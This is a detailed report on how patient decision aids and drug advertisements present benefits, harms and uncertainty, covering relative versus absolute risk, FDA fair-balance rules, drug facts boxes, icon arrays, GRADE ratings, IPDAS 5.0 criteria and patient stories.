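People who write decision aids take their figures from medical journals, where controlled trials often report only relative effects, as Elliott, Skydel and colleagues (2020) note in *Characteristics and Reporting of Number Needed to Treat, Number Needed to Harm*. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a 2009 review of 344 articles on health inequalities. Among the abstracts that gave any measure of effect, 88% gave only a relative one and 2% gave both relative and absolute measures. Inequalities research compares social groups more often than drugs, so these shares may be different for treatments. CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for trials, recommends giving both measures, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*.

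*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* reports that clinical guidelines on cancer screening also used mismatched formats about half the time. One example is the US Preventive Services Task Force's guidance on sigmoidoscopy, in which a doctor examines the lower bowel with a tube. The Task Force, a government advisory panel, reported that screening reduced the risk of death by 59%, and that the instrument perforates the bowel in roughly 1 of every 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. A reader cannot weigh these against each other, because a 59% reduction could mean one life saved in 20 or one in 2,000, depending on the risk of death without screening. The paper also criticizes writers for calling harms "risks" and hedging them, while describing benefits as if they were certain. A program that looked only for mismatched numbers would miss this difference in wording.

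Advertisements in medical journals rarely contain outcome figures, and the few they have are usually relative. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* brings together counts from several countries. Relative reductions appeared in 29 of 130 advertisements in one study and 13 of 174 in another. Neither study found any absolute reductions, and a third found only one among 245 advertisements. These counts all date from 2004 or earlier, so current practice may be better.

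Patient leaflets often make harms look too large by describing side effects with words such as "common", which in European leaflets covers anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. *Words or numbers?* pooled ten studies in which people estimated how often a side effect occurs. Those who read "common" gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher than those who read a number. For "rare" the gap was 10 points. Numbers don't fully solve the problem, since only 9% to 50% of the people who received one gave the correct probability, depending on the study. But if a leaflet on the invented drug gave the heart attacks as "3 in 100 instead of 4" and called bleeding "common", many readers would imagine dozens of bleeds per 100 people, and the mismatch would make the drug look worse than it is.

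### Fair balance in American drug advertising

The United States is one of the few countries where companies may advertise prescription drugs to the public, and its law has required balance in those advertisements for decades. The statute requires each advertisement to include a brief summary of side effects, contraindications (reasons why some people should not take the drug) and effectiveness. According to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate "Adequate Provision" For Broadcast Prescription Drug Advertising*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires printed advertisements to carry the whole summary, with essentially every side effect on the drug's official label. It lets television and radio advertisements instead give a "major statement" of the most important risks, if the company makes "adequate provision" for people to find the full label elsewhere, such as on a website.

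The major statement supplies what regulators call fair balance. Since 2007 the law has required companies to present it in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner", and an FDA rule finalised in November 2023 sets five standards for doing so. According to Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026), the agency also finalised guidance in 2023 on how companies should present figures for efficacy and risk. Unlike a rule, guidance doesn't bind companies.

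These requirements deal mainly with whether an advertisement mentions the risks and whether people can understand those risks. An advertisement for the invented drug could meet the wording above by announcing "25% fewer heart attacks" and then calmly and legibly listing serious bleeding among the risks. Viewers could not learn from it that the drug causes as many serious bleeds as it prevents heart attacks.

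The Trump administration began to tighten enforcement on drug advertising in September 2025. In its announcement, the FDA said it was concerned that patients were not seeing "a fair balance of information about drug products". It sent thousands of letters telling companies to remove misleading advertisements, and more than 100 enforcement letters. In its April 2026 budget request, the agency asked Congress for more power. The proposal, quoted in Mondaq's *FDA Pushes For Broader Powers*, would let it treat a drug as misbranded if its advertisement "lacks fair balance and creates a misleading impression" about what the drug is approved for or how well it works.

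The larger change is a plan to abolish the "adequate provision" route. HHS, the health department that includes the FDA, calls it a loophole that has let companies advertise without fully disclosing side effects. In July 2026 the government added to its list of planned regulations a proposed rule that would require broadcast advertisements to contain the full brief summary, with publication expected in December 2026. Levy and Wasserstein (2026) argue in *Coming Soon*, a post on a food and drug law blog, that this could effectively ban such advertisements by making them too long to afford. Opponents have taken up that argument, as in the title of Zywicki (2026), *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*. Any final rule will probably also face a free speech challenge.

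Levy, a lawyer, also says in RAPS's *FDA cracks down on drugs ads* that people are confusing the major statement, which provides fair balance, with the separate requirement to make the full label available. She has a point, because listing side effects for several minutes without frequencies would tell viewers more about possible harms but not how likely they are. A single line with four numbers, two for heart attacks and two for bleeding, would inform them better.

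### Drug facts boxes

The drug facts box works on that principle. It is a short table, developed by the American researchers Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, that shows what happened to people who took a drug and to people who did not. For the invented drug it would look something like this:

| Over ten years, out of 100 people | Without the drug | With the drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
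| Have a heart attack | 4 | 3 | 1 fewer |
| Have a serious bleed | 1 | 2 | 1 more |

Every row of the box uses the same format, the same group of people and the same period. A relative figure would stand out, which makes it hard to mismatch the framing by accident. The box also gives the totals for both groups, so the reader can see that 96 out of 100 people avoid a heart attack without the drug.

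The difference column uses the incremental wording discussed above. The 2013 primer for developers notes that Schwartz and her colleagues' box included phrases like "5 more women get…". It also notes that one trial of a decision aid found such wording worked best alongside a visual display such as an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected people coloured in. Incremental wording tends to lower concern about side effects, so a developer should use it for both benefits and harms or for neither.

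### Objections to absolute figures

Supporters of relative figures have a good statistical argument. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* of absolute risk in systematic reviews, a study protocol from 2013, summarises evidence that relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute ones. If a drug cuts heart attacks by a quarter among high-risk patients, it will often cut them by roughly a quarter among low-risk patients too, but it will prevent far fewer heart attacks per 100 patients. If a trial in people with a 20% risk found 5 fewer heart attacks per 100, a leaflet could not promise the same reduction to people with a 4% risk, because only about 4 in 100 of them would have a heart attack without the drug.

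The table applies the same 25% reduction to three groups. It assumes the drug adds 1 bleed per 100 people in each group, which real drugs may not do.

| Heart attacks per 100 without the drug, over ten years | With the drug | Fewer heart attacks per 100 | Extra bleeds for each heart attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |

The relative effect is the same in all three rows, yet most people in the top row would probably want the drug and most in the bottom row probably would not. The statistical argument therefore doesn't justify printing relative figures for patients. The person who prepares the aid needs the relative effect to work out each row, but the reader needs the row that applies to them.

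Time frames raise a harder problem. Over one year, the invented drug prevents about 1 heart attack per 1,000 people, which sounds hardly worthwhile. Over thirty years, if the yearly risks stayed constant, it would prevent nearly 3 heart attacks per 100 people but also cause nearly 3 extra bleeds, so a longer period makes both effects look larger without making the drug look better. Heart attack risk actually rises with age, so a 45-year-old who sees only a ten-year figure may underestimate what decades of treatment would do. Using different periods for benefits and harms is misleading. For example, "1 fewer heart attack per 100 over ten years, 1 extra bleed per 1,000 each year" describes equal effects, but almost anybody would misread it.

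There is hardly any research on how people respond to treatment effects reported over different periods. Benda and colleagues found one result on perceived effectiveness, in which people rated a stop-smoking treatment as more effective over one month than over twelve. The treatment really did have a lower success rate over twelve months, because ex-smokers relapse over time, so the result is little evidence of how people would judge heart drugs. A cautious developer would use the longest period that the trials support, for both benefits and harms, and say so if the treatment is meant to continue beyond it.

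The last objection is that an absolute figure needs a baseline risk, and the baseline may be unknown. Smokers and non-smokers read the same general leaflet, and researchers may never have measured the baseline for a rare condition or for a group that trials exclude. Switching to a relative figure makes the missing baseline easier to overlook, but readers still need it to know what "25% lower" means for them. A leaflet can show several baselines, as in the table above, and explain who belongs in each row. An AI assistant can ask about age, smoking and blood pressure before it gives a number, and show the several rows if the person doesn't know.

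Comparing a person's risk with the average can also sway them. In one experiment that Benda and colleagues rated highly, people attached more importance to a drug's effectiveness when they read that their risk was above average than when they read it was below average, although the risk was the same. "Your risk is 4 in 100" is therefore safer wording than "your risk is higher than most people's".

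IPDAS 5.0 classes its criteria on event rates, meaning how many people have each outcome with each option, as enhancing. This is partly justified, since an aid on a rare disease should not fail for lacking figures that nobody has. A rule against mismatched framing would be much easier to meet. An aid with no figures would pass, and an aid with figures would only have to present benefits and harms in the same way, which the event rates from any trial make possible. The old "equal detail" wording came close to such a rule. Under the newer wording, "a balanced manner", raters can still fail an aid for writing "25% fewer heart attacks, 1 more bleed per 100 people", but they have to notice the mismatch without a prompt.

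## Common denominators, icon arrays and other formats for comparing options

Absolute figures can still mislead if an aid presents them out of different totals, over different periods or on charts with different scales. IPDAS 5.0 has a group of enhancing criteria for these problems. Much of the evidence behind them comes from two companion reviews by the same nine experts. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues) covers how to state a risk, and *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids* (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) covers comparisons and pictures. The experts relied on their own knowledge of the literature rather than a systematic search, so some of their advice rests on only a few studies.

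### One denominator for every option

Suppose that 1 in 20 people get a wound infection after one operation and 4 in 100 after another. The first operation is riskier, because 1 in 20 is the same as 5 in 100, but a reader who compares the 1 with the 4 will think the second is. This mistake is called denominator neglect, which *Do Icon Arrays Help Reduce Denominator Neglect?* (Garcia-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer, 2010) defines as focusing on how often something happened without considering how many chances it had to happen. IPDAS 5.0 prevents it with a common denominator, so that the reader compares 5 in 100 with 4 in 100.

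*Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment that shows how much unequal denominators can mislead people. In one version, participants read that 80 of 800 untreated patients and 5 of 100 treated patients died. The drug halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but a reader who compares 80 deaths with 5 would think it prevented nearly all of them. Among people with low numeracy (skill with numbers), 71% overestimated the drug's effect, compared with 25% of people with high numeracy. If the group sizes had been reversed, 40 of 800 treated patients and 10 of 100 untreated patients would have died, and the same reader might have concluded that the drug caused deaths.

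Many readers can't convert the figures themselves. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* cites a national survey in which a quarter of Americans could not identify the largest risk among 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. "1 in x" figures are especially awkward because a bigger number means a smaller risk. They also make risks feel slightly larger than other formats do, even to numerate people, and Bonner and colleagues advise developers to avoid them.

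People understand and remember 100 more easily than 10,000, so 100 is the usual denominator. But if one outcome is rare, its figure can become a fraction of a person, such as 0.1 out of 100, which is hard to picture. In that case, Bonner and colleagues suggest giving every figure out of 1,000, even those that would work out of 100.

Researchers disagree about whether percentages or counts of people are easier to understand. According to Bonner and colleagues, percentages work better for comparing two risks because the reader handles one number for each option instead of two. But in one condition of an experiment with healthcare professionals, *From numerical to empathy* found smaller errors with "X in 100" than with percentages. *Beyond Fracture Probability* also reports that doctors who had to work out what a positive test result meant did much better with counts. The difference in tasks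 may explain the disagreement, since comparing two finished figures is easier than combining several. IPDAS 5.0 accepts either format.

### The same period and the same scale

Risks of different diseases, like benefits and harms, need to be given over the same period, because readers tend to notice the number and ignore the years. If an aid gave cancer risk over a lifetime and heart disease risk over ten years, cancer would seem the greater threat even if it weren't. Where trials report one outcome at five years and another at ten, Bonner and colleagues recommend using the five-year figures for both.

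The criterion on scales prevents the same error in charts. For the invented drug, a developer might draw heart attacks on a chart that runs from 0 to 5 per 100 and bleeds on one that runs from 0 to 100. The fall from 4 heart attacks to 3 would take up a fifth of the first chart's height, and the equal rise in bleeds a hundredth of the second's. Starting the first chart's axis at 2 would make the heart attack bar half as tall with the drug as without it. Trevena and colleagues found that people with low graph literacy, the ability to read charts, rely more on the heights of bars and attend less to the labels, so these distortions affect them most.

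A risk figure also needs to state which group it describes. In an example from Bonner and colleagues, a doctor tells a woman that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. She may take this to mean that she will have problems in a third of her own sexual encounters. The doctor can prevent this misunderstanding by saying that of 100 people who take the drug, 30 to 50 have sexual problems.

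### Numbers and words

For both print and speech, IPDAS 5.0 recommends numbers over words such as "common", which lead people to greatly overestimate the risk of side effects. Some patients still prefer words because they seem easier. Some newer studies found that combining the two to suit everyone, as in "common (3 in 100)", also leads to overestimates, and the revised criterion tells developers to be careful with combinations.

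Richter, Jansen and colleagues (2024) examined 198 Dutch aids in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* and found that 149 described at least one risk in words alone. The developers of four aids had worked with patients who had limited health literacy, and those four described risks only in words or not at all. Leaving out numbers may be a sensible adaptation, or it may deprive people of figures they could have used with help. Bonner and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any research has tested whether every patient needs numbers first.

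People can also find a number hard to interpret unless they are told whether it is good or bad. In experiments using figures on the quality of hospital care, labels such as "poor" and "excellent" helped less numerate people to use the figures and made them rely less on their mood. But labels can lead people to choices that don't match their values, and calling a test result "abnormal" changed people's intentions more than the number did. The IPDAS voters were probably right to reject a criterion that favoured labels, since whether a 9% risk is high depends on what the patient would gain by accepting it.

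"Heart age" expresses a person's risk of heart disease as an age, which implies a judgment about that risk. It compares them with someone whose risk factors are average or ideal, and the result varies with the calculator. In one experiment, people remembered their heart age better than a five-year percentage risk but found it less credible, and those at low risk overestimated their risk after seeing their heart age.

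### Survival and death

"90 in 100 survive" and "10 in 100 die" describe the same result. Trevena and colleagues report, from a systematic review and two randomised trials, that people tend to choose more cautiously when they read about survival than when they read about deaths. IPDAS 5.0 therefore includes a criterion for giving both rates.

Few developers state both the positive and the negative version of a rate. Richter and colleagues found that only 10 of the 198 Dutch aids did. They scored strictly, counting an icon array only if the words beside it gave both versions, and 92 of the aids contained an array. Even so, most readers of these aids saw only one side in words. Giving both rates doesn't make the text perfectly neutral, because one has to come first.

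### Pictures of the part and the whole

A bar that shows only the people who have a side effect encourages denominator neglect because it leaves out everyone else. Such bars make risks look larger and make people more willing to take a drug or pay to avoid the risk. IPDAS 5.0 recommends icon arrays and stacked bars because they show the affected people as part of the whole group.

People read an icon array more accurately when the coloured figures are grouped in a block. Scattering them at random better conveys that nobody knows who will be affected, and it makes people feel less certain about the risk. Findings are mixed on whether person-shaped icons work better than plain dots.

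### An experiment on five design choices

Tamoxifen can prevent a first breast cancer in women at high risk, but it can cause blood clots, cataracts and cancer of the womb lining. Researchers gave more than 600 such women an online decision aid about the drug and randomly varied five of its features. Each woman saw one of 16 combinations, so the researchers could estimate the effect of every feature from a single trial. Three reports evidently cover the same trial, though the number of women differs slightly between them: Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge, Risk Perceptions*; Zikmund-Fisher, Ubel and colleagues (2008), in *Communicating Side Effect Risks in a Tamoxifen Prophylaxis Decision Aid*; and Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*.

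| Feature | Versions | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Icon arrays or numbers alone | With arrays, women understood added risks better, thought side effects more common and were less likely to say they would take tamoxifen |
| Wording of side effects | Total risk or added risk | Added risk made side effects seem smaller, but women who saw it without arrays understood it poorly |
| Order | Side effects first or benefits first | Women who read about side effects last worried more about them and thought less of the drug |
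| Other diseases | With or without the risks of illnesses such as colon cancer | Including them removed the order effect and reduced interest in seeking more information |
| Denominator | 100 or 1,000 | No difference among the headline findings |

The icon arrays improved women's understanding and made them less inclined to take the drug. This doesn't show that the arrays were biased, because women who understand a drug better may reasonably turn it down. But it means that a developer who uses arrays for the side effects and only text for the benefits could bias the aid, even with identical denominators.

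The order effect is harder to avoid, because every aid has to put something last. IPDAS 5.0 has no separate criterion on order, but it has one on putting risks in the context of other diseases, the remedy that worked for Ubel and colleagues. None of the 198 Dutch aids provided that context. Developers may have been wary because the choice of comparison can itself influence people. For example, a 1 in 100 risk of a side effect looks trivial next to the lifetime risk of heart disease and alarming next to the risk of being struck by lightning.

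### Where the evidence on pictures conflicts

Trevena and colleagues call the general case for pictures strong, though the effects are usually small to moderate. Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009) tested whether icon arrays improve accuracy even when the numbers are already clear, and later researchers cite the study as evidence that arrays help people with low numeracy. The randomised trial *Crowd-figure-pictograms improve women's knowledge about mammography screening* also favoured pictures.

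Other comparisons have been less favourable to icon arrays. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* cites a study of cancer screening in which people understood a fact box with numbers as well as one with icon arrays. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* notes that there is little evidence that arrays are better than other graphs for people with low numeracy and graph literacy. It cites a survey in which people enrolled in Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, understood bar graphs significantly better than arrays.

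A study of breast cancer treatment found that an array with two options was easier to understand than bar graphs or displays with four options. The number of options may matter as much as the type of picture. Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2008), in *Simpler Risk Graphics Can Improve Understanding of the Incremental Benefit*, criticised an online tool for cancer doctors that showed four stacked bars, including bars for options that might not apply to the patient.

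Trevena and colleagues report that icon arrays are more accurate than bars for risks of about 1% or more, as long as there aren't too many coloured figures to count. They also report that graphs of any kind make little difference to how people see a risk of 0.2%.

Graph literacy probably explains some of the remaining conflict. Pictures help most when people struggle with numbers but can read a chart. People who struggle with both may do better with numbers alone, so an aid with only pictures would fail some of the readers it is meant to help. Graph-literate people can often compare two arrays even when the denominators differ, which others often can't do.

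Asking readers which format they want isn't a reliable way to choose one, because people like pie charts and clock-shaped charts but understand them poorly, and dislike plain tables but understand them well. IPDAS 5.0 dropped an older criterion that let patients choose between words, numbers and diagrams. Stacey and colleagues don't explain why, but the change fits this evidence.

### Plain text and speech

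Most of these criteria concern numbers and wording, so a doctor in conversation or an AI assistant can follow them without graphics. For the invented drug, a spoken version could be: "Think of 100 people like you over the next ten years. Without the drug, 4 have a heart attack and 96 don't. With it, 3 do and 97 don't. Without the drug, 1 has a serious bleed and 99 don't. With it, 2 do and 98 don't." This version uses the same group size and period throughout, and it gives both frames. Like an icon array, it includes the unaffected people, which helps because people who hear only the numerator tend to overestimate the risk.

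Written answers can put the same figures in a table, which older adults understand especially well. Text without pictures should give both total risks, not just the added risk, because women in the tamoxifen trial understood the added risk poorly when it was given alone. A chat window can print a grid of symbols, but the results for drawn arrays may not apply to it, and a screen reader might read a hundred symbols aloud to a blind user.

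An assistant can also tailor figures to the person, but the evidence for doing so is limited. Trevena and colleagues cite a systematic review of 25 trials of computer-based aids in which tailoring was associated with lower knowledge. The reviewers thought the tailoring had been too superficial to be useful, so better tailoring might help. Online heart risk calculators also give different answers for the same patient, so a personal figure can be precise but inaccurate.

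Order remains a problem in any answer, especially a spoken one, because the listener can't look back at the first half. Adding the risks of other diseases might help, as it did for tamoxifen, but it gives the listener more numbers to remember. An assistant could instead choose at random whether to start with benefits or harms. Each person would still hear one side last, but the assistant would not push everyone who asked about the drug in the same direction.

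## Scientific uncertainty and the quality of the evidence

The statement "Out of 100 people who take the drug for ten years, 3 have a heart attack" follows every rule on denominators and time frames but can still look more certain than it is. A reader might ask which 3 people will have a heart attack, whether the number is really 3, or whether the studies were any good. These questions concern different kinds of uncertainty, and a decision aid needs different wording to answer each.

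### Chance, imprecision and weak evidence

Chance remains even when the figure is exactly right. Among people who take the invented drug, about 3 in 100 will have a heart attack, and nobody knows which 3. The figure describes the group well but an individual less well, because each person either has a heart attack or doesn't. Bonner and colleagues point out that for a single patient, a probability expresses someone's confidence about the future, not an observed fact.

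Imprecision arises because researchers study a limited number of people, and another set of volunteers would have produced a slightly different figure. Statisticians usually express this as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. If *C* is the risk without treatment, *T* the risk with it and *n* the number of people in each group, the range for the difference is roughly:

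(*C* − *T*) ± 1.96 × √[*C*(1 − *C*)/*n* + *T*(1 − *T*)/*n*]

The invented drug cuts heart attacks from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100. With 10,000 people in each group, the range runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 fewer heart attacks per 100. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from 2.6 fewer to 0.6 more, so the smaller trial can't rule out slight harm. The best estimate is 1 fewer in both cases, so a leaflet that prints only the estimate would be the same for either trial.

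The range assumes the trial was otherwise sound. If the researchers lost touch with the patients who did badly, the drug will look better than it is, and recruiting more patients will only narrow the range around the wrong figure. A well-run trial can also be a poor guide if it enrolled men in their fifties and the reader is a woman of 80. Both problems weaken the evidence, and the formula for the range doesn't detect them. Bonner and colleagues call a range around a number "direct" uncertainty and doubts about the underlying studies "indirect" uncertainty.

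An aid could express the three kinds like this:

| Kind | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Chance | "Of 100 people who take the drug for ten years, 3 have a heart attack. Nobody can tell in advance which 3." |
| Imprecision | "Our best guess is 1 fewer heart attack per 100 people. It could be anything from 3 fewer to 1 more." |
| Weak evidence | "These figures come from one trial, which lost track of many patients. Better studies could change them." |

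### GRADE ratings

Most reviewers who want to summarise the strength of evidence in a word use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so the evidence on a drug may be strong for heart attacks and poor for bleeding.

| Rating | What the reviewers believe |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
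| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | It may be substantially different |
| Very low | It is probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens to people, generally starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws in how researchers ran the studies, results that are imprecise or vary between studies, evidence about different people or outcomes from the ones in question, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can also raise it, for example when an observed effect is very large.

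Evidence can be rated "low certainty" because the trials were too small to give a precise estimate or because they were badly run. These problems call for different kinds of caution, since a small trial can err in either direction, while a trial that lost its sickest patients errs in the drug's favour. An aid with room for one more sentence should give the reason along with the rating.

### What readers do with it

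Experiments on communicating scientific uncertainty are scarce. According to *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found only eight controlled studies, six of them randomised. The paper also reports that writers cannot list every source of doubt without overloading readers and pushing them back onto mental shortcuts. Writers therefore have to choose which doubts to mention, which gives them another opportunity to slant an aid.

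Giving a range seems to do little harm to readers' trust. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* summarises research in which ranges often had only very small effects on trust in the number or in whoever supplied it. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026) concludes that ranges may slightly lower trust in particular numbers without harming trust in the source. Researchers have done much less testing of how statements about the quality of the studies affect trust.

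Readers' understanding of uncertainty is the larger problem. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, researchers gave adults in two populations the results of a trial of glasses as a public health measure. They randomly varied whether the text described the certainty of the evidence in GRADE's terms, in plain language or not at all, and whether it included a margin of error. Compared with no description, plain language helped people understand how certain the evidence was, but most participants still got it wrong. The margin of error helped a minority interpret the figure for the glasses, but it also made people think the evidence as a whole was weaker than it was.

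That last result matters for anyone who plans to print a range and a rating together. A GRADE rating already accounts for imprecision, so a reader who sees "moderate certainty" and then a wide range may count the same doubt twice. The researchers warn that communicating uncertainty poorly could add to confusion and lead to poor decisions.

Confidence intervals also need explaining, because patients have to understand that a trial studies a sample and that its result is an estimate for a larger population. Few information materials try to teach this. *Comprehension of confidence intervals*, which describes materials for people with multiple sclerosis, found no systematic evaluation of ways to teach it. Simple labels can help people see whether uncertainty is high or low, according to Bonner and colleagues, but these labels carry the same risk of distorting choices as labels on other figures.

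People tend to avoid an option when they learn that its risks are poorly known, a pattern called ambiguity aversion. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, most prefer a jar with 50 red and 50 black balls to a jar with an unknown mixture, although they have no reason to expect fewer red balls in the second. Bonner and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments with hypothetical medical choices and advise caution in stating uncertainty, because it may bias people against the uncertain option. These experiments do not show how strong the effect is in patients who face a real decision and can ask a doctor what the statement means.

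### Why IPDAS 5.0 made uncertainty optional

The criterion on the uncertainty around probabilities was compulsory in 2013, but Stacey and colleagues list it as "demoted" to the enhancing tier. It is the only criterion they list this way, and they do not explain the change. Volk and colleagues describe the essential criteria as "necessary to reduce biased decisions", so the demotion implies that an aid can leave out this uncertainty without biasing decisions.

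The evidence available at the time suggests some likely motives for the vote, although the voters may have had others. The 2021 reviewers had just warned that statements of uncertainty can themselves sway choices, and had found little research on how to word them, so requiring such statements as a guard against bias would be hard to justify. The 2013 arrangement was also odd because it made probabilities optional but required aids to describe the uncertainty around them, which an aid without figures could not do. Existing aids also rarely mentioned any uncertainty beyond chance, so a strict rule would have failed a great many of them.

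These are good reasons to doubt a rule that every aid must print ranges, but weaker reasons to drop every requirement to tell readers how good the evidence is. IPDAS 5.0 adds an essential criterion that an aid should rest on the best available evidence, but if that evidence is one poor trial, an aid can meet the criterion without telling readers that the trial was poor. Describing the quality of the evidence, for instance with GRADE, is only an enhancing criterion.

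### How often aids report their evidence

For the 2021 update, an IPDAS review team searched five sources for every publicly available decision aid and found 471. Two assessors independently recorded what each aid disclosed about its evidence.

| What the aid disclosed | Share |
|---|---|
| Year of creation or update | 97% of 471 |
| At least one scientific reference | 67% of 471 |
| Explicit update or expiry policy | 19% of 471 |
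| Any of the steps used to find and select evidence | 14% |
| Quality of the evidence | 14% |

Of the 314 aids with references, 44% cited a systematic review, 39% cited a guideline and 23% cited a randomised trial. A systematic review gathers and appraises all the studies on a question. Fewer than three in ten of all the aids, with or without references, cited one. The share based on one is probably higher, since guidelines often draw on systematic reviews. In 35% it was unclear which statement the references supported, and IPDAS 5.0 has a new enhancing criterion on this point.

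The assessors measured what aids disclosed, and an aid may rest on excellent evidence without mentioning it. But a patient can't tell that aid from one its developer wrote from memory. The gap between the first and third rows is also a problem for patients, because nearly all of them can see that an aid dates from, say, 2014, but few can find out whether anybody has checked it since. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* found complete citations in 80% of its 51 aids, but it covered a narrower field, so the difference may not mean that aids have improved.

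### When one option is better studied

Leaving out uncertainty makes readers overconfident. It doesn't favour either option if the evidence for both is equally good, but it can if the evidence is unequal. Suppose researchers have given the invented drug to 10,000 people and a newer drug to 100. The table shows results that the two trials might produce, with approximate 95% ranges.

| Out of 100 people over ten years | Invented drug, 10,000 people | Newer drug, 100 people |
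|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks, best estimate | 3 | 2 |
| Heart attacks, range | 2.7 to 3.4 | 0.6 to 7 |
| Serious bleeds, best estimate | 2 | 0 |
| Serious bleeds, range | 1.7 to 2.3 | 0 to about 3 |

The last cell uses the rule of three, a rule of thumb that if none of *n* people had an event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. An aid that printed only the best estimates would show the newer drug doing better on both outcomes. Even with one denominator, one time period and neutral language, it would steer readers towards a drug that might cause more heart attacks and more bleeds than the older one.

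Lists of side effects are lopsided because doctors discover rare harms only after many people have taken a drug. The better-studied drug therefore usually has the longer list, and readers may take the shorter list as a sign of safety.

An aid can also bias readers against the less-studied option if it doesn't explain why evidence is lacking. Suppose it gives precise figures for a back operation but says only that there is "no good evidence" for an exercise programme. Many readers will conclude that exercise doesn't work, even though nobody has run a decent trial. The aid needs to say that researchers haven't tested the programme properly, so that readers don't assume they tested it and found no benefit.

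A decision aid should disclose when one option has been studied less than another, even though ambiguity aversion may push readers towards the better-studied one. Avoiding a poorly studied drug need not be a mistake. A patient who prefers the older drug because 10,000 people have taken it has a good reason, and a patient whom the older drug has failed may sensibly take a chance on the new one. Neither can act on a difference that the aid conceals. Disclosure can unbalance an aid when the warning is vague, because readers can take it to mean that a treatment is bad. "The real figure could be better or worse than this" is more accurate than "the evidence is uncertain", and probably less discouraging.

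IPDAS 5.0 explains balance partly as being "complete", which for Abhyankar and colleagues included uncertainties. A strict rater could therefore fail an aid for hiding a large gap in the evidence, but nothing in the essential tier tells raters to look for one. A conditional rule would be more useful than the old criterion. Where the evidence for the options differs markedly in quality or amount, the aid would have to say so and describe the evidence for every option on the same scale. This rule would not penalize aids without figures, but it would fail the one in the table. A grader without much medical knowledge could apply the second half of the rule to an AI assistant's answer by checking whether an answer that comments on the evidence for one treatment does so for the others, but only someone who knows the trials could spot an unmentioned gap.

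Decision aids should also show where evidence is missing. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recommends doing so with, for instance, empty cells in a standard table. Its example is a cancer drug that regulators approved on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about. There may be no evidence that such a drug helps patients live longer or better. The table should still include rows for survival and quality of life, preferably marked "not yet known", because some readers would read a blank as zero.

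## Patient stories and testimonials

A decision aid can report that 20 in 100 people still have pain after an operation, and how good the evidence is, without describing the pain. Readers may want to know whether those people can sleep, climb stairs or go back to work. Many developers include stories to show this, in which a patient or an actor describes what happened. But a story about living with an outcome also gives readers an impression of how likely that outcome is and which option to choose, and one patient's experience is a poor guide to either.

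### Why developers include stories

*Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?* (Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues, 2021), the latest IPDAS review of the subject, reports that developers use stories mainly to hold people's attention and to convey what patients go through. People tend to find stories more engaging than plain information, remember them better and raise fewer objections while reading. All three effects help a health campaign, but the last is a drawback in a decision aid, because the developer wants readers to raise objections.

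Stories may also reach people whom other formats don't. In the previous IPDAS review, *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* (2013), Bekker, Winterbottom and colleagues found that people with lower literacy responded more positively to aids with stories, and people with higher literacy more negatively. The studies measured literacy in different ways, and the reviewers call the results mixed.

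Stories can also be used to correct affective forecasting errors, which are mistakes in predicting how one will feel. Someone may expect a colonoscopy or a stoma (an opening in the abdomen for waste) to be unbearable, though most people who have one cope. Shaffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which stories reduced such errors, but the paper's title describes them as "targeted, but not representative, experience narratives". The researchers had chosen the stories to correct a particular mistake, and a developer who does the same gives up on showing a typical range of patients.

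### How a story outweighs a statistic

Narrative bias is the tendency of a story to override a reader's judgement of risk. *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives*, a 2020 systematic review, reports that it can occur even when readers also see how common the outcome is. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (2024) describes an experiment in which stories about side effects made vaccination seem riskier and reduced people's intention to vaccinate. Across the studies it discusses, stories generally affected perceived risk and intentions more than the statistics did.

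One patient's story should barely change a risk estimate. If an operation failed for 200 of the 1,000 patients in a trial, the failure rate was 20%. Adding one more patient whose operation failed makes it 201 of 1,001, or 20.08%, so a reader who hears that patient's story and raises their estimate above 20.08% is making an error.

A story can also legitimately change how bad the reader thinks a failed treatment would be. A woman who learns that a failed operation means a second one and six months on crutches may decline surgery without misjudging the odds. An experiment that records only people's choices can't distinguish this kind of learning from narrative bias, so researchers need to ask people separately how likely they think each outcome is and how much they would mind it.

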